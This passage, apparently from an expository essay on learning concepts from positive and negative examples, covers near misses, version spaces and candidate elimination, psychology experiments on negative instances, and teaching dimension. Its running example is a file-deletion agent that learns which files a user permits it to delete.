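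Young and colleagues showed that with two bounds, the order of a given set of examples does not affect the final result, though it can affect whether the program has to back up along the way. If the program attributes the far miss above to its wedge, it lowers the upper bound on shape to "brick", and a later arch with a wedge on top forces it to back up. If all the positive examples come first, it never has to back up. Near misses are still needed, because if the positive examples have left an irrelevant feature undecided, a far miss could lead the program to restrict that feature, and no later positive example would expose the mistake.

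The two bounds also leave the program dependent on hand-built knowledge. Bundy's user has to write a description of every structure, supply the trees of related terms and list which trees may appear in the definition of an arch. It is less clear how much of this Winston did by hand. McLure and colleagues say that he used hand-generated descriptions, whereas Minsky and Papert describe a program that analysed scenes with the help of an earlier vision program, SEE. Either way, someone had decided in advance that support and contact were worth recording. Minsky and Papert acknowledged that their learning programs had many built-in "innate ideas".

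### Finding near misses by analogy

In 2010, McLure and colleagues at Northwestern University tried to reduce the teacher's role. Their program learns from labelled sketches, and separate software works out spatial relations such as "above" and "touches" from the drawing. When the program receives a positive example, it searches its memory for a similar negative one, and vice versa. If the two are similar enough, it treats them as a near miss, even though nobody presented them together. It also counts each example of one concept as a negative example of every other, so a sketch of a bridge can help teach "arch".

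If the two sketches differ in more than one way, the program provisionally treats every difference as important. In one case it compared an arch with a wedge on top to a structure with a block on top and touching pillars. It concluded that an arch must have a wedge on top, which is wrong, and that a structure with both a block on top and touching pillars is not an arch, which is too narrow. When it later merged the first arch with one that had a block on top, it dropped the wedge requirement. It had already learned from the second arch that touching pillars alone disqualify a structure, and it kept that simpler condition.

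The researchers tested the program on 44 sketches of arches, bridges, triangles, squares, and the bones of arms and legs, training it on 33 at a time and testing it on the other 11. It classified 79% correctly using overall similarity alone and 86% correctly with near misses, a gain of only three sketches. The number of sketches it wrongly accepted as examples of a concept fell from eight to two, but the number it wrongly rejected rose from one to four because some of its conditions were too strict. A learner that treats every difference as important will tend to wrongly reject examples in this way.

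The program found its own pairs, but people still had to draw suitable sketches and label them. The researchers had drawn 16 of the 44 sketches as false arches, triangles and squares that closely resembled real ones. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can pick out useful comparisons from a collection that contains near misses, but not how often it would find such comparisons in a collection that nobody had prepared.

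## What a negative example rules out in a version space

McLure and colleagues' program classified three more sketches correctly with near misses than without them, but that doesn't show how much a single near miss helps. In the file example, we can count how many rules each refusal eliminates, using a method that Tom Mitchell published in 1977.

*Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) discusses the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. The method finds every rule that fits the positive and negative examples. Winston's program followed one guess at a time and sometimes had to backtrack. Mitchell's method never has to, because it discards a rule only when an example contradicts it.

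The version space is the set of rules that agree with every example so far. The four rules left after the user's second permission were a version space.

### Keeping only the edges

An agent with 244 rules could list them all and cross off the ones that fail, but most hypothesis spaces are far too large for that. Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (2004), in *Version spaces and the consistency problem*, credit a 1982 paper of Mitchell's with representing the version space by just two boundaries. The specific boundary, S, contains the narrowest rules in the version space, and the general boundary, G, contains the broadest. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explains that these are enough to recover the rest. A rule belongs to the version space exactly when it is at least as general as some rule in S and at least as specific as some rule in G.

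The agent updates the boundaries by candidate elimination. At the start, S contains only the rule that allows nothing, and G contains only the rule that allows anything. After a positive example, the agent broadens S just enough to include it and removes any rule in G that excludes it. After a negative example, the agent narrows G just enough to exclude it and removes any rule in S that includes it. The agent keeps a newly broadened rule only if some rule in G is at least as general, and a newly narrowed one only if some rule in S is at least as specific. It is finished when S and G contain the same single rule.

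The user has already permitted two deletions. Now suppose the user forbids two more of the colleague's documents, both in the project folder.

| The user's verdict | S | G | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | "nothing" | "anything" | 244 |
| Permits the user's own log: old, backed up, temporary folder | exactly this kind of file | "anything" | 32 |
| Permits a colleague's document: old, backed up, project folder | "old and backed up" | "anything" | 4 |
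| Forbids a similar document that is old but has no backup | "old and backed up" | "backed up" | 2 |
| Forbids a similar document that has a backup but is new | "old and backed up" | "old and backed up" | 1 |

The first refusal shows how G narrows. To exclude the refused document, the agent could add any one of five requirements to "anything": that the file be new, be backed up, belong to the user, sit in a temporary folder or be a log. All but "backed up" would exclude a file the user has already permitted, so only that requirement remains.

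The agent can use the boundaries before it has finished learning. Under the test in Riddle's lecture slides, *Concept Learning*, if every rule in S allows deleting a file, then every rule in the version space does, and if no rule in G allows it, no rule in the version space does. After the first refusal, the agent may therefore delete old files with a backup and must spare every file without one. Only new files with a backup, which make up 8 of the 32 kinds, remain undecided.

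If the user had instead started by refusing a *new* document without a backup, the agent would have ruled out only the rule "anything". Three rules would remain, and G would contain two of them, "old" and "backed up", each of which could explain the refusal.

### Counting what a refusal eliminates

The number of rules that a forbidden file eliminates depends on which file the user chooses. When the user has permitted only the first log, 32 rules remain, and each either requires or ignores each of that log's five values. The user then forbids a file that differs from the log in k attributes.

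The refusal eliminates the rules that would have allowed this file. A rule that requires the log's value for any of the k changed attributes already forbids the file, so it remains. The eliminated rules are the ones that ignore all k changed attributes. They may require or ignore each of the other 5 − k, so there are 2⁵⁻ᵏ of them. In general, with n attributes, the refusal eliminates 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ rules, a share of 1/2ᵏ.

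If the user *permits* the same file, the agent keeps exactly the rules that a refusal would have eliminated and drops the rest. The table compares the two verdicts. Halving the candidates takes one bit of information if the agent considers all the remaining rules equally likely.

| Attributes changed | Rules eliminated by a refusal | Information | Rules eliminated by a permission | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
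| 1 | 16 | 1 bit | 16 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 8 | 0.42 bits | 24 | 2 bits |
| 3 | 4 | 0.19 bits | 28 | 3 bits |
| 4 | 2 | 0.09 bits | 30 | 4 bits |
| 5 | 1 | 0.05 bits | 31 | 5 bits |

A near miss eliminates sixteen times as many rules as the farthest miss. Permitting a file and forbidding one have such different effects because these rules are lists of requirements, and a file has to meet all of them. *An Analytical Comparison of Some Rule-Learning Programs* (Bundy, Silver and Plummer, 1985) points out that one failed condition is enough to stop a rule from applying. So when the user permits a file, the agent can drop every requirement that the file fails. When the user forbids one, the agent learns only that the file fails at least one requirement, and each extra difference adds another requirement that could be the reason.

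We can also measure a refusal by how much it shows about *other* files. Suppose the forbidden file differs from the log only in having no backup. Every remaining rule then requires a backup, so the agent knows that all 16 kinds of file without one are off-limits, including new documents that belong to a colleague. If the forbidden file is also new, the agent can be sure only about the 8 kinds that are both new and without a backup. The number is again 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. For a file that differs from the log in all five attributes, it is 1, so the agent learns only about the kind of file the user has just forbidden.

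A refusal that comes before any permission can't be a near miss, because there is no permitted example for it to be near. It eliminates 32 of the 244 rules, about 0.2 bits, whichever file the user picks, whereas a first permission eliminates 212.

The assumption that all the rules are equally likely matters too. If the agent were already 90% sure that the user required a backup, the near miss without one would give it only about 0.15 bits of information. Near misses are most useful for teaching requirements that a learner doesn't expect.

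### Vary what you permit, not what you forbid

The right-hand side of the table shows why the colleague's document was a useful second example. It differed from the first log in three attributes, so it left 2² = 4 rules. The user could not have chosen a better one, because any file that differed in four attributes would have been new or without a backup. A permitted file that differed in all five would have left only the rule "anything", but a user who permits such a file does allow everything.

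A teacher should therefore first show positive examples that vary as widely as the concept allows, then negative examples that each change one thing. Winston's arch lesson used the opposite order, with the teacher showing the near misses before varying the lintel. Varying the permitted files first removes irrelevant detail, so many more files then count as near misses.

The order of the examples doesn't affect the final result of candidate elimination, as Riddle notes. It does affect how much of the version space each example eliminates. Suppose the user had forbidden the colleague's old document without a backup straight after permitting the first log. That document differs from the log in four attributes, so the refusal would have eliminated 2 of the 32 rules, "old" and "anything". When the refusal comes after the second permission, it eliminates the same two rules, but they are then half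 of the four that are left.

A program that keeps only one rule has to respond to a far miss immediately. Bundy and colleagues list five options: the program can pick one difference and back up if that proves wrong, create a new rule for each difference, ask the teacher which difference matters, ignore the example, or avoid the problem by seeing all the positive examples first. Candidate elimination is closest to creating a rule for each difference, except that it keeps the alternative rules together in G and removes them as later examples contradict them.

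Refusals alone can't identify the intended rule, however well the user chooses them. Without the second permission, two near misses, one on age and one on backup, would reduce the 32 rules to 8. All eight require a file to be old and backed up, but they differ on owner, location and type. Every other file the user could forbid is either new or not backed up, so all eight rules forbid it already. No further refusal could eliminate any of them, just as no permission could eliminate the four rules left earlier. G would be correct, but S would still describe only the first log.

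### Why far misses can be left out

Smith and Rosenbloom (1990) prove in *Incremental Non-Backtracking Focusing* that if a set of examples is enough to identify a concept, the positive examples and near misses in the set are enough by themselves. Their proof covers concepts whose features have tree-structured values, such as "brick" under "prism" under "object". The file rules are a simple case of such concepts, so the result holds for them too.

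Suppose the examples have left only "old and backed up". Only a refusal could have eliminated "old", because "old" allows everything the correct rule allows. So the user must have forbidden some old file. The correct rule forbids that file too, so it must lack a backup. It fails exactly one requirement, which makes it a near miss. By the same reasoning, the user must have forbidden a new file with a backup. These two refusals also eliminate "anything", so the agent could have ignored every other refusal.

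The result assumes that there are enough examples to narrow the version space to one rule. If the user stops early, a far miss may be the only evidence against some rule. The agent also can't always recognise a near miss when it arrives, because an example that seems to differ in four ways may turn out to differ in only one relevant way once more permissions come in, so it has to keep its negative examples, or at least some record of them.

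Leaving out the far misses saves a lot of computation. The number of rival rules in G can grow exponentially with the number of far misses, and candidate elimination can need exponential time and memory. Smith and Rosenbloom's algorithm needs time proportional to the number of positive examples times the number of negative examples times the number of features. Its memory grows only with the number of negative examples times the number of features, which is roughly the memory needed to store the negative examples.

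### Storing the examples instead

Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (1997), in *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets*, do without S and G altogether. The agent stores the examples and, when it needs an answer, checks whether any rule in the hypothesis space fits them. Computer scientists call this check the consistency problem.

Suppose the agent has stored the four verdicts from the first table and finds one of the user's own logs, which is new and has no backup. It first assumes that the user has permitted the file. The narrowest rule that covers all three permitted files is then "anything", which would also allow the two forbidden documents, so no rule fits. It then assumes that the user has forbidden the file, and "old and backed up" fits, so the agent can conclude that the file is off-limits. If a rule had fitted both times, the agent would have known that its examples didn't settle the question.

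For the file rules, this check is fast. The agent finds the values that all the permitted files share and sees whether any forbidden file has them all. Hirsh and colleagues show that most of what people do with version spaces is tractable whenever the consistency problem is tractable. Their approach works even where the boundaries are infinite or don't exist. Suppose the rule is "up to x megabytes", where x can be any real number, and the user permits a 5 MB file and forbids a 10 MB one. Any limit from 5 up to, but not including, 10 fits. There is no largest limit, so G has no member. The agent can still tell that a 4 MB file is allowed and a 12 MB file isn't.

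This lets version spaces be used with less computation, but it doesn't make them more tolerant of wrong labels, because the check still requires a rule that fits every label.

### When the user makes a mistake

Suppose the agent has narrowed the possibilities to one rule, "old and backed up", and the user then refuses an old, backed-up log by clicking the wrong button. The agent eliminates its only remaining rule. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* warns that a single misclassified example can disrupt the whole system in this way.

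An empty version space at least shows that something is wrong, but other mistakes go unnoticed. Suppose that after the first two permissions, the user absent-mindedly approves a new file with a backup, which leaves "backed up" and "anything". The user then correctly refuses an old file without a backup, and only "backed up" remains. S and G now match, so learning appears complete, and the agent will delete new files that the user wanted to keep. If the user later objects to one of these deletions, the version space will be empty, but the agent won't know which verdict was wrong.

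The agent could guard against one mistaken verdict by keeping every rule that at most one verdict contradicts, but the four examples from the first table would then leave it with 38 rules instead of one. It would need 12 verdicts, on three files of each of the four kinds, to be sure of identifying the rule despite one mistake.

Hirsh's *Incremental Version-Space Merging* drops the requirement that a version space contain only rules that strictly fit the data. Instead, each new piece of information contributes its own set of acceptable rules, which can be any set that two boundaries can describe. The agent keeps the rules that belong to all of these sets. If a verdict might be unreliable, the agent can use a larger set for it, so that one error doesn't eliminate the correct rule.

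Hirsh's *Generalizing Version Spaces* (1994) shows how the same method can also handle ambiguous data and background knowledge. In the file example, the user might point to an old file without a backup and a new file with one, and say that one of the two is off-limits. The acceptable rules are those that forbid at least one of them, so the agent would eliminate only "anything" from the four rules left after the second permission. The background knowledge might be a company policy that prohibits deleting anything without a backup. The acceptable rules would then be those that require a backup, and the agent could eliminate both "old" and "anything" without seeing a forbidden file.

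### When no rule on the list is right

Candidate elimination can find the user's rule only if that rule is in the hypothesis space. If the user would accept any file that is old *or* backed up, correct verdicts can leave the agent with no rule, as in the first version of the file example. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives a similar example, a newspaper reader. After five articles, two rules remain, "crime" and "crime, but not local". Both imply that the reader will skip a music article that isn't about crime, although the learner has never seen such an article. If the reader does read one, no rule is left.

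An empty version space doesn't show which assumption has failed. Bundy and colleagues note that the cause may be a wrong label, an "or" in the concept, or a set of features too crude to express it. Each cause needs a different repair, and a program that tries them all runs into a combinatorial explosion.

One way to handle an "or" is to learn several rules and allow a file if any of them allows it. "Old or backed up" then becomes two rules, "old" and "backed up". A forbidden file is a negative example for both, but it is harder to decide which rule each permitted file belongs to, since an old file with a backup could be an example of either.

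Another fix is to learn which files are forbidden instead. A user who accepts any file that is old or backed up forbids exactly the files that are "new and without a backup", which is one of the 244 rules. The advice to the teacher then reverses: the forbidden files should vary as widely as possible, and each permitted file should differ from a forbidden one in a single attribute. So the advice to keep negative examples close holds when a case has to meet every requirement to belong to the concept, but not in general.

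Letting the agent consider all 2³² sets of files would avoid the problem but, as explained earlier, leave it unable to infer anything about kinds of file it hasn't seen. A near miss would give it one bit of information, the same as the farthest miss. After the four verdicts that were enough to identify the rule earlier, S would contain only the set of the two kinds the user has permitted, and G would contain only the set of everything except the two kinds the user has forbidden. Counting these two, 2²⁸ sets, or about 268 million, would still be possible.

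The agent can consider every set and still generalise if it *prefers* some sets to others. Among the programs that Bundy and colleagues compared, only Ross Quinlan's learned concepts with an "or" flawlessly. It builds decision trees, which sort cases by testing one feature at a time. Decision trees can represent any set of files, so a program that builds them must prefer small trees in order to generalise. A refusal can then change its predictions about files it has never seen, but none of those predictions is certain, because some larger tree always fits the same examples and gives the opposite answer.

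## How people learn from negative examples

Candidate elimination uses all the information in a negative example, but people may not. In 1933 the psychologist K. L. Smoke reported that adding negative examples did not help people learn concepts faster. Carl Hovland pointed out in 1952 that such a result could mean either that people reason badly about negative examples or that the examples contained little information.

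### Equal information, unequal results

The 81 cards that Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin used for the experiments in *A Study of Thinking* (1956) illustrate Hovland's point. The cards vary in four features: the number of figures (one, two or three), their shape (cross, circle or square), their color (red, green or black) and the number of borders (one, two or three). Suppose a learner knows that the concept specifies exactly two of these features, as "red circles" does. There are 54 such concepts. One positive card leaves 6 of them possible, while one negative card leaves 48. Two well-chosen positive cards can identify the concept, but it would take at least nine negative cards to do the same. A learner may therefore reason well and still do worse with negative cards.

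Hovland and Walter Weiss removed this imbalance in 1953 by building sets of positive and negative examples that carried the same information. People still did worse with only negative examples than with only positive ones. They did better when they could see all the examples at once, and many found the concept from negative examples alone. So Hovland's objection was right about earlier experiments, but it didn't explain the whole difference.

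Denny and Benjafield, in *Concept identification strategies used for positive and negative instances* (1969), looked for the rest of the explanation in people's reasoning. They showed each of thirty psychology students five rows of letters, one row at a time. The hidden concept was "contains A, D, E and G". The first row had all eight letters from A to H and was positive. Each later row left out a different letter, which for half the students was one the concept didn't need, so the row was positive, and for the others was one it did need, so the row was negative. Each negative row was thus a near miss, and it showed whether the concept needed the missing letter, just as each positive row did.

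At the end, the students said which letters belonged to the concept. Those who had seen positive rows got an average of 7.3 of the eight letters right, and those who had seen negative rows got 2.7 right.

The students also explained how they had reached each conclusion. Most had reasoned that if a letter is missing from a row, the concept doesn't need it. This is correct for a positive row but backwards for a negative one, which fails because the letter is missing. Of the 13 students in the negative group who paid attention to the missing letters, nine made this mistake. The four who drew the correct inference all did well. Memory can't explain the difference, since earlier rows and the students' own notes stayed in view.

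The scores probably exaggerate how much better people understand positive examples. In both tasks, four letters were never left out, so students couldn't tell from the rows whether the concept needed them. A student who assumes that the letters left out don't matter and the ones always present do will get all eight right from the positive rows and all eight wrong from the negative ones. An earlier report, *Interpretation of information that an instance is positive or negative* (Denny and Benjafield, 1968), found that students misinterpreted both kinds of example equally often. Their reasoning happened to give correct conclusions when the examples were positive.

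People get much better at learning from negative examples with practice. In 1961 Vaira Freibergs and Endel Tulving gave people 20 problems in a row, using only positive examples for one group and only negative examples for the other. The negative group did far worse at first, but by the end the difference had nearly disappeared. In *Concept formation by kindergarten children in a card sorting task*, children first mastered two sets of problems that each gave two positive examples, then quickly mastered problems with one positive and one negative. These results suggest that people can learn to use negative examples, though someone who meets an occasional refusal in ordinary life doesn't get such concentrated practice.

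### Changing one feature at a time

Bruner and his colleagues also let people choose which cards to ask about. Some people started from one positive card and changed a single feature at a time, a strategy the researchers called conservative focusing.

Suppose the concept is "red circles" and the first positive card has three red circles and two borders. The learner asks about a card with *two* red circles and two borders. It is positive, so the number of figures doesn't matter. A card with three *green* circles is negative, so the colour matters. A card with three red *crosses* is also negative, so the shape matters. A card with a different number of *borders* is still positive, so the borders don't matter. The learner has found the concept after asking about four cards, and the two negative ones were near misses.

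Young and colleagues argued that Winston's arch program was an attempt at focusing, applied to features that form hierarchies. Focusing suits people because they need to remember only the starting card and what each change showed. Some participants in Bruner's experiments tracked particular hypotheses instead, and struggled when they had to work without seeing the cards.

Some people gambled by changing two or more features at once. This saves questions if the new card is positive but produces a far miss if it is negative.

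Denny and Benjafield's negative rows were the ones a careful focuser would have asked about, yet most students misread them. Perhaps a near miss is easier to interpret when the learner has made the change on purpose, though neither experiment tested this.

### Testing a guess

Once people have a guess, they tend to look for cases that fit it. Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, published in 1960, is the best-known demonstration. Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, learn whether each one fitted, and announce the rule when they were confident. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Only six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt.

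A typical student guesses "numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both fit, so the student becomes more confident. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the guessed rule but fits the real one. The student needs a *positive* example that lies outside the guess, and can find one only by testing a case that seems likely to be negative.

Many psychologists took this as evidence that people try to confirm what they already believe. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that the positive test strategy, their name for testing examples you expect to fit the rule, is often sensible because such an example can turn out not to fit. Whether that can happen depends on how the guess relates to the real rule.

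Suppose the user's rule is again "old and backed up", which allows 8 of the 32 kinds of file, and the agent picks a kind of file at random to test its guess.

| The agent's guess | Chance that a file the guess allows is refused | Chance that a file the guess forbids is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| "old and a log" | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| "old" | 1/2 | 0 |
| "old, backed up and a log" | 0 | 1/7 |

When the guess partly overlaps the real rule, as "old and a log" does, testing files that fit the guess and testing files that don't can both reveal the error, but the first is three times as likely to do so. When the guess is too broad, only testing files that fit it can reveal the error. An agent that guesses "old" can therefore overcome the subset problem by asking about old files it chooses instead of waiting for permissions.

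The strategy fails completely when the guess is too narrow, as in the last row of the table. Every file the agent expects to be allowed to delete is allowed, so it never learns that the user would also permit deleting documents. Wason's task has this structure, because every sequence that goes up by two is also an increasing sequence. His starting example made the problem worse by suggesting a much narrower rule than the real one.

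The strategy is also weak when most cases belong to the concept. Suppose the user forbids only new files without a backup, and the agent believes the user forbids only new documents. Each rule allows 24 of the 32 kinds of file. Testing a file the agent expects to be allowed has a 1/6 chance of exposing the error, while testing one it expects to be forbidden has a 1/2 chance. Klayman and Ha's defence therefore depends largely on the assumption that the concept is uncommon. That is true of many everyday questions, such as what causes a particular illness, but a learner needs some idea of how common the concept is before it can choose the better test.

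Rewording the feedback helps people considerably. In 1980 Ryan Tweney and colleagues asked participants to discover two rules, one for "DAX" sequences and one for "MED" sequences. The DAX rule was Wason's, and every other sequence was MED. About 60% of participants found the rule on their first attempt. The answers carried the same information as Wason's "yes" and "no", but a sequence that would have received a "no" was now an example of MED. That fits Denny and Benjafield's finding that people know what to do with a positive example and often apply the same reasoning to a negative one.

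People can still learn from being told they are wrong. In *The relative effectiveness of positive and negative information feedback* (1970), students who were told only when they were wrong did better than students who were told only when they were right. But correcting a learner's own answer is different from presenting a negative example and leaving the learner to work out what it shows.

### Choosing examples for a lesson

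In 1972 Robert Tennyson, F. Ross Woolley and M. David Merrill predicted which mistakes students would make after seeing badly chosen examples. They taught the concept of trochaic metre in poetry, in which stressed and unstressed syllables alternate, starting with a stressed one. They varied how difficult the items were, how much the examples differed from one another, and whether each example was paired with a non-example that resembled it in irrelevant respects.

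| Difficulty | Examples | Non-examples | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | Varied | Matched | Correct classification |
| Hard only | Varied | Unmatched | Accepts poems in other metres |
| Easy only | Varied | Matched | Rejects less obvious trochaic poems |
| Easy to hard | Similar | Unmatched | Treats an irrelevant shared feature as part of the concept |

The students largely made the predicted mistakes. This is good evidence that a set of examples can produce a particular misunderstanding, but weaker evidence that matching non-examples to examples helps. Whenever the non-examples were unmatched, the lesson also differed from the successful one in either the difficulty or the variety of its examples, so we can't tell from the results how much of the harm came from the lack of matching.

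Tennyson, in *Effects of negative instances in concept acquisition using a verbal learning task* (1973), took the same approach to teaching adverbs to 260 seventh-grade students. When he removed the negative examples in a second task, the students' answers on the test that followed were random, so positive examples alone weren't enough, at least for that material.

Siegfried Engelmann and Douglas Carnine turned the idea into rules for teachers in *Theory of Instruction* (1982). The first rule is to show what a concept includes by presenting very different examples one after another and giving them the same label. The second is to show where the concept ends by giving different labels to two cases that are almost identical. In a lesson on "slanted", a teacher might label a pencil, a ladder and a roof as slanted, then lay the pencil flat and say it is no longer slanted. The count of eliminated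 rules in the previous section supports the same advice. Athabasca University's *About this Exercise*, a note on the design of a psychology exercise, cites a 1980 study by Carnine as evidence for the second rule. The non-examples in that study lacked just one critical feature.

Results from ordinary school subjects are less consistent. Curley (1980) reviewed several in *The Effect of Varying Proportions of Positive and Negative Instances*. Richard Shumway found that mathematics students who saw about equal numbers of positive and negative examples were less likely to apply a concept too broadly than those who saw only positive ones. In a 1972 study by Swanson, sixth-graders learned environmental concepts such as "habitat" without definitions, and negative examples helped them tell members from non-members. The advantage disappeared when Swanson repeated the study with definitions. In Feldman's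 work on geometric symmetry, students who saw just two positive examples of each concept also avoided overgeneralising better than the control group, which suggests that negative examples are not essential.

Curley concludes that a mixture of positive and negative examples is better when students have no definition, and that the choice of examples matters less when they have one. That makes sense, since a definition already states the requirements that students would otherwise have to infer from near misses.

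A 1971 review by Clark found that most studies favoured positive examples alone. The concepts used in those studies may partly explain this result. Curley reports that Bourne and Guy suggested in 1968 that people learn faster from whichever group of examples is more uniform. In most laboratory tasks, that group is the positive examples, because they all meet the same list of requirements. With a concept such as "old or backed up", the files that don't fit are more alike than those that do, because they are all neither old nor backed up, so people should learn faster from negative examples.

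### Do near misses beat far ones?

Research on "contrasting cases" examines what people notice when they compare examples side by side. The cases don't have to include negative examples. A 2011 experiment by Daniel Schwartz and colleagues used none: eighth-graders studied buses carrying different numbers of clowns as an introduction to density. Students who had to invent a measure of crowdedness were more likely to notice the ratio and use it later than students who learned the formula first and then practised on the same buses. Both groups were shown the useful contrast, but that didn't guarantee they would look for it.

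Louis Alfieri, Timothy Nokes-Malach and Christian Schunn combined 57 experiments on case comparison in a 2013 meta-analysis. Comparing cases improved learning by about half a standard deviation relative to other ways of studying them. Asking learners to look for similarities was one of the features associated with larger gains. In much of this research, learners compare several cases of the same principle, so it supports showing varied positive examples more directly than showing near misses.

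Interleaving means mixing examples of different categories instead of studying one category at a time. When a student sees a painting by one artist straight after a painting by another, each is in effect a negative example of the other artist's style. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Matthias Brunmair and Tobias Richter found that interleaving had a moderate benefit overall, 0.42 standard deviations, which rose to 0.67 for paintings, but that it made learning worse for lists of words. The benefit tended to be larger when the categories were hard to tell apart, as one would expect if people were using the contrast to find small differences.

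In a study published in 2016, Dedre Gentner and colleagues tested close and distant pairs in a children's museum in Chicago. Children compared a sturdy model building that had a diagonal brace with a wobbly one that didn't. For some children the two buildings were otherwise very similar, and for others they looked quite different. The children who had seen the similar pair were more likely to use a diagonal brace when they later worked on a building themselves. One reason may be that they had fewer differences to consider. Another is that they could more easily match the parts of one building to the parts of the other, which Winston's program had trouble doing with far misses.

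Near misses seem to teach people more than far ones if people interpret them correctly, which younger children often fail to do. In 2009 Rubi Hammer and colleagues gave children and adults pairs of objects and told them whether the two belonged to the same category. From about the age of six, children learned nearly as well as adults from same-category pairs. They did much worse with pairs from different categories, even when the researchers chose these to be equally informative.

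Even for adults, the extra care takes time. Smoke's 1933 participants were no faster with negative examples, but he thought they were more accurate, especially on difficult concepts, and made fewer "snap judgements". A teacher can help by asking about the feature that matters instead of leaving learners to find it. Curley reviews three sets of studies, by Frayer, Swanson and Feldman, in which students who already had a definition benefited when the examples came with such questions.

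## How few examples a helpful teacher needs

A teacher who knows the rule can choose examples that eliminate the alternatives quickly. How many examples this takes depends on which alternatives the learner considers and on what the learner assumes about the teacher.

### Teaching sets

A teaching set for a rule is a set of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other in the hypothesis space. The teaching dimension of a hypothesis space is the fewest examples with which a teacher can teach its hardest rule. Ayumi Shinohara and Satoru Miyano introduced the idea in 1991, and Goldman and Kearns developed it independently in *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1992).

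A user and an agent could manage with two examples for any rule if they agreed on a code. The 32 kinds of file form 496 pairs, so they could list a different pair for each of the 244 rules. The user would point to two files and the agent would look up the rule, regardless of the verdicts on those files. Goldman and Kearns exclude such codes by requiring the examples to work for *any* learner whose guess fits all of them, including one that has never seen the list.

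Finding the smallest teaching set can be hard. Each example eliminates some of the wrong rules, and the teacher wants to eliminate all of them with as few examples as possible. Goldman and Kearns show that this is the same as the minimum set cover problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact method. A teacher who always picks the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules gets within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible number of examples.

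### A near miss for every requirement

If a rule is a list of requirements that fixes the values of r out of n attributes, its smallest teaching set has min(r + 2, n + 1) examples.

The teacher starts with two positive examples that share the r required values and differ in every other attribute, which leaves only the shared values as possible requirements. The teacher then gives r near misses, each changing one of those values. "Old and backed up" fixes two of the five attributes, so it takes four examples, and the four verdicts that identified it earlier are a smallest possible teaching set.

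| Example | Verdict | What it does | Rules left if the user omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's old log, backed up, in a temporary folder | Permitted | Shows which value each requirement could have | 8 |
| A colleague's old document, backed up, in a project folder | Permitted | Shows that owner, location and type don't matter | 29 |
| A similar document without a backup | Forbidden | Shows that a backup is required | 2 |
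| A similar document that is new | Forbidden | Shows that the file must be old | 2 |

Leaving out the second permission does by far the most damage. Each refused document would then differ from the only permitted one in four attributes, so both would be far misses and together eliminate just three of the 32 rules.

The user needs at least four examples. With only one permission, the agent could still believe that the user allows exactly that kind of file, because a rule that forbids everything else fits any refusal. Each requirement also needs its own refusal. If a rule has r requirements and the user gives only r − 1 refusals, the agent could explain each refusal by one requirement that the file fails, and a rule with at most r − 1 requirements would fit every example. When a rule fixes all n attributes, one permission is enough because no attribute can vary, so the total is n + 1.

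The number of examples needed grows with the requirements in the rule rather than with the variety of files. If the agent recorded 20 attributes, there would be over a million kinds of file, but teaching "old and backed up" would still take four examples.

Random examples are much less efficient than examples chosen by a good teacher. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, compare the two for rules over six attributes. A good teacher needs at most seven examples. The standard formula for random examples gives 96, and even that many guarantee only a 95% chance of finding a rule that is wrong at most 10% of the time. Six attributes allow only 64 different cases, so the formula is very conservative and the real gap is probably smaller.

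Goldman and Kearns work out the number for other kinds of rule too. Suppose a rule permits files whose size and age, both whole numbers, each fall within a certain range. The teacher can permit the smallest, newest file in the range and the largest, oldest one, then forbid four files that each fall just outside one limit. With d ranges, this takes 2d + 2 examples, however wide the ranges are.

Rules with an "or" are harder to teach. The teacher can teach each alternative separately, but Goldman and Kearns' method works only if the learner knows how many alternatives there are. Examples can force the learner to add an alternative, but they can't limit how many it adds.

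### Teaching that nothing is forbidden

Suppose the agent considers a different set of 33 rules. One is "anything", and the others are "anything but this kind of file", one for each of the 32 kinds. If the user has an exception in mind, a single refusal identifies it. If the user has none, they must permit all 32 kinds to show this, because each permission rules out only one possible exception.

Goldman and Kearns use a class like this to show the worst case. The rule "anything" needs |C| − 1 examples, where |C| is the number of rules in the class. No rule in any class can need more, because each well-chosen example eliminates at least one wrong rule. But if the agent stops considering "anything", the teaching dimension falls from 32 to 1. They prove that whenever a class has a teaching dimension of |C| − 1, removing a single rule reduces it to 1.

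If the agent considers only its original 244 rules, the user can teach it the rule "anything" by permitting two files that differ in all five attributes. The rule becomes difficult to teach when the agent allows for the possibility that any single kind of file might be an exception, because the user then has to rule out each exception separately. Near misses can't speed this up, because the user forbids nothing and so has none to show.

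The same problem arises in reverse when a learner suspects that everything is off-limits. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, point out that if the learner is also considering ordinary lists of requirements, the user can teach "nothing is allowed" only by refusing every possible case, because any kind of file not yet refused could be the one kind that is allowed. Strictly speaking, the teaching dimension of the agent's 244 rules is therefore 32, the number of refusals this one rule needs, although the other 243 need at most six examples each.

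For such cases, Goldman and Kearns suggest teaching an easier rule first and then listing the cases where the real rule differs. The user would forbid one kind of file and then lift the ban. This works only if the agent understands that the second step is a complete list of corrections, so the method falls outside the original model.

### Learners that expect help

The learners so far need so many examples partly because they don't consider why the teacher chose them. An agent that expects the user to be helpful can infer more. Suppose it considers the 33 rules and the user gives one example, a permitted file. If there were an exception, a helpful user would have given a refusal instead, because one refusal would have identified the exception. The agent can therefore conclude that nothing is forbidden.

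Zilles and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a general method called recursive teaching. The teacher and learner each work out which rules are easiest to teach, note the examples that teach them, and set those rules aside. They then do the same with the remaining rules, which now have to be distinguished from fewer others, and continue until none are left. Among the 33 rules, the 32 with an exception come first, and each needs one refusal. "Anything" is then the only rule left, so it needs no examples.

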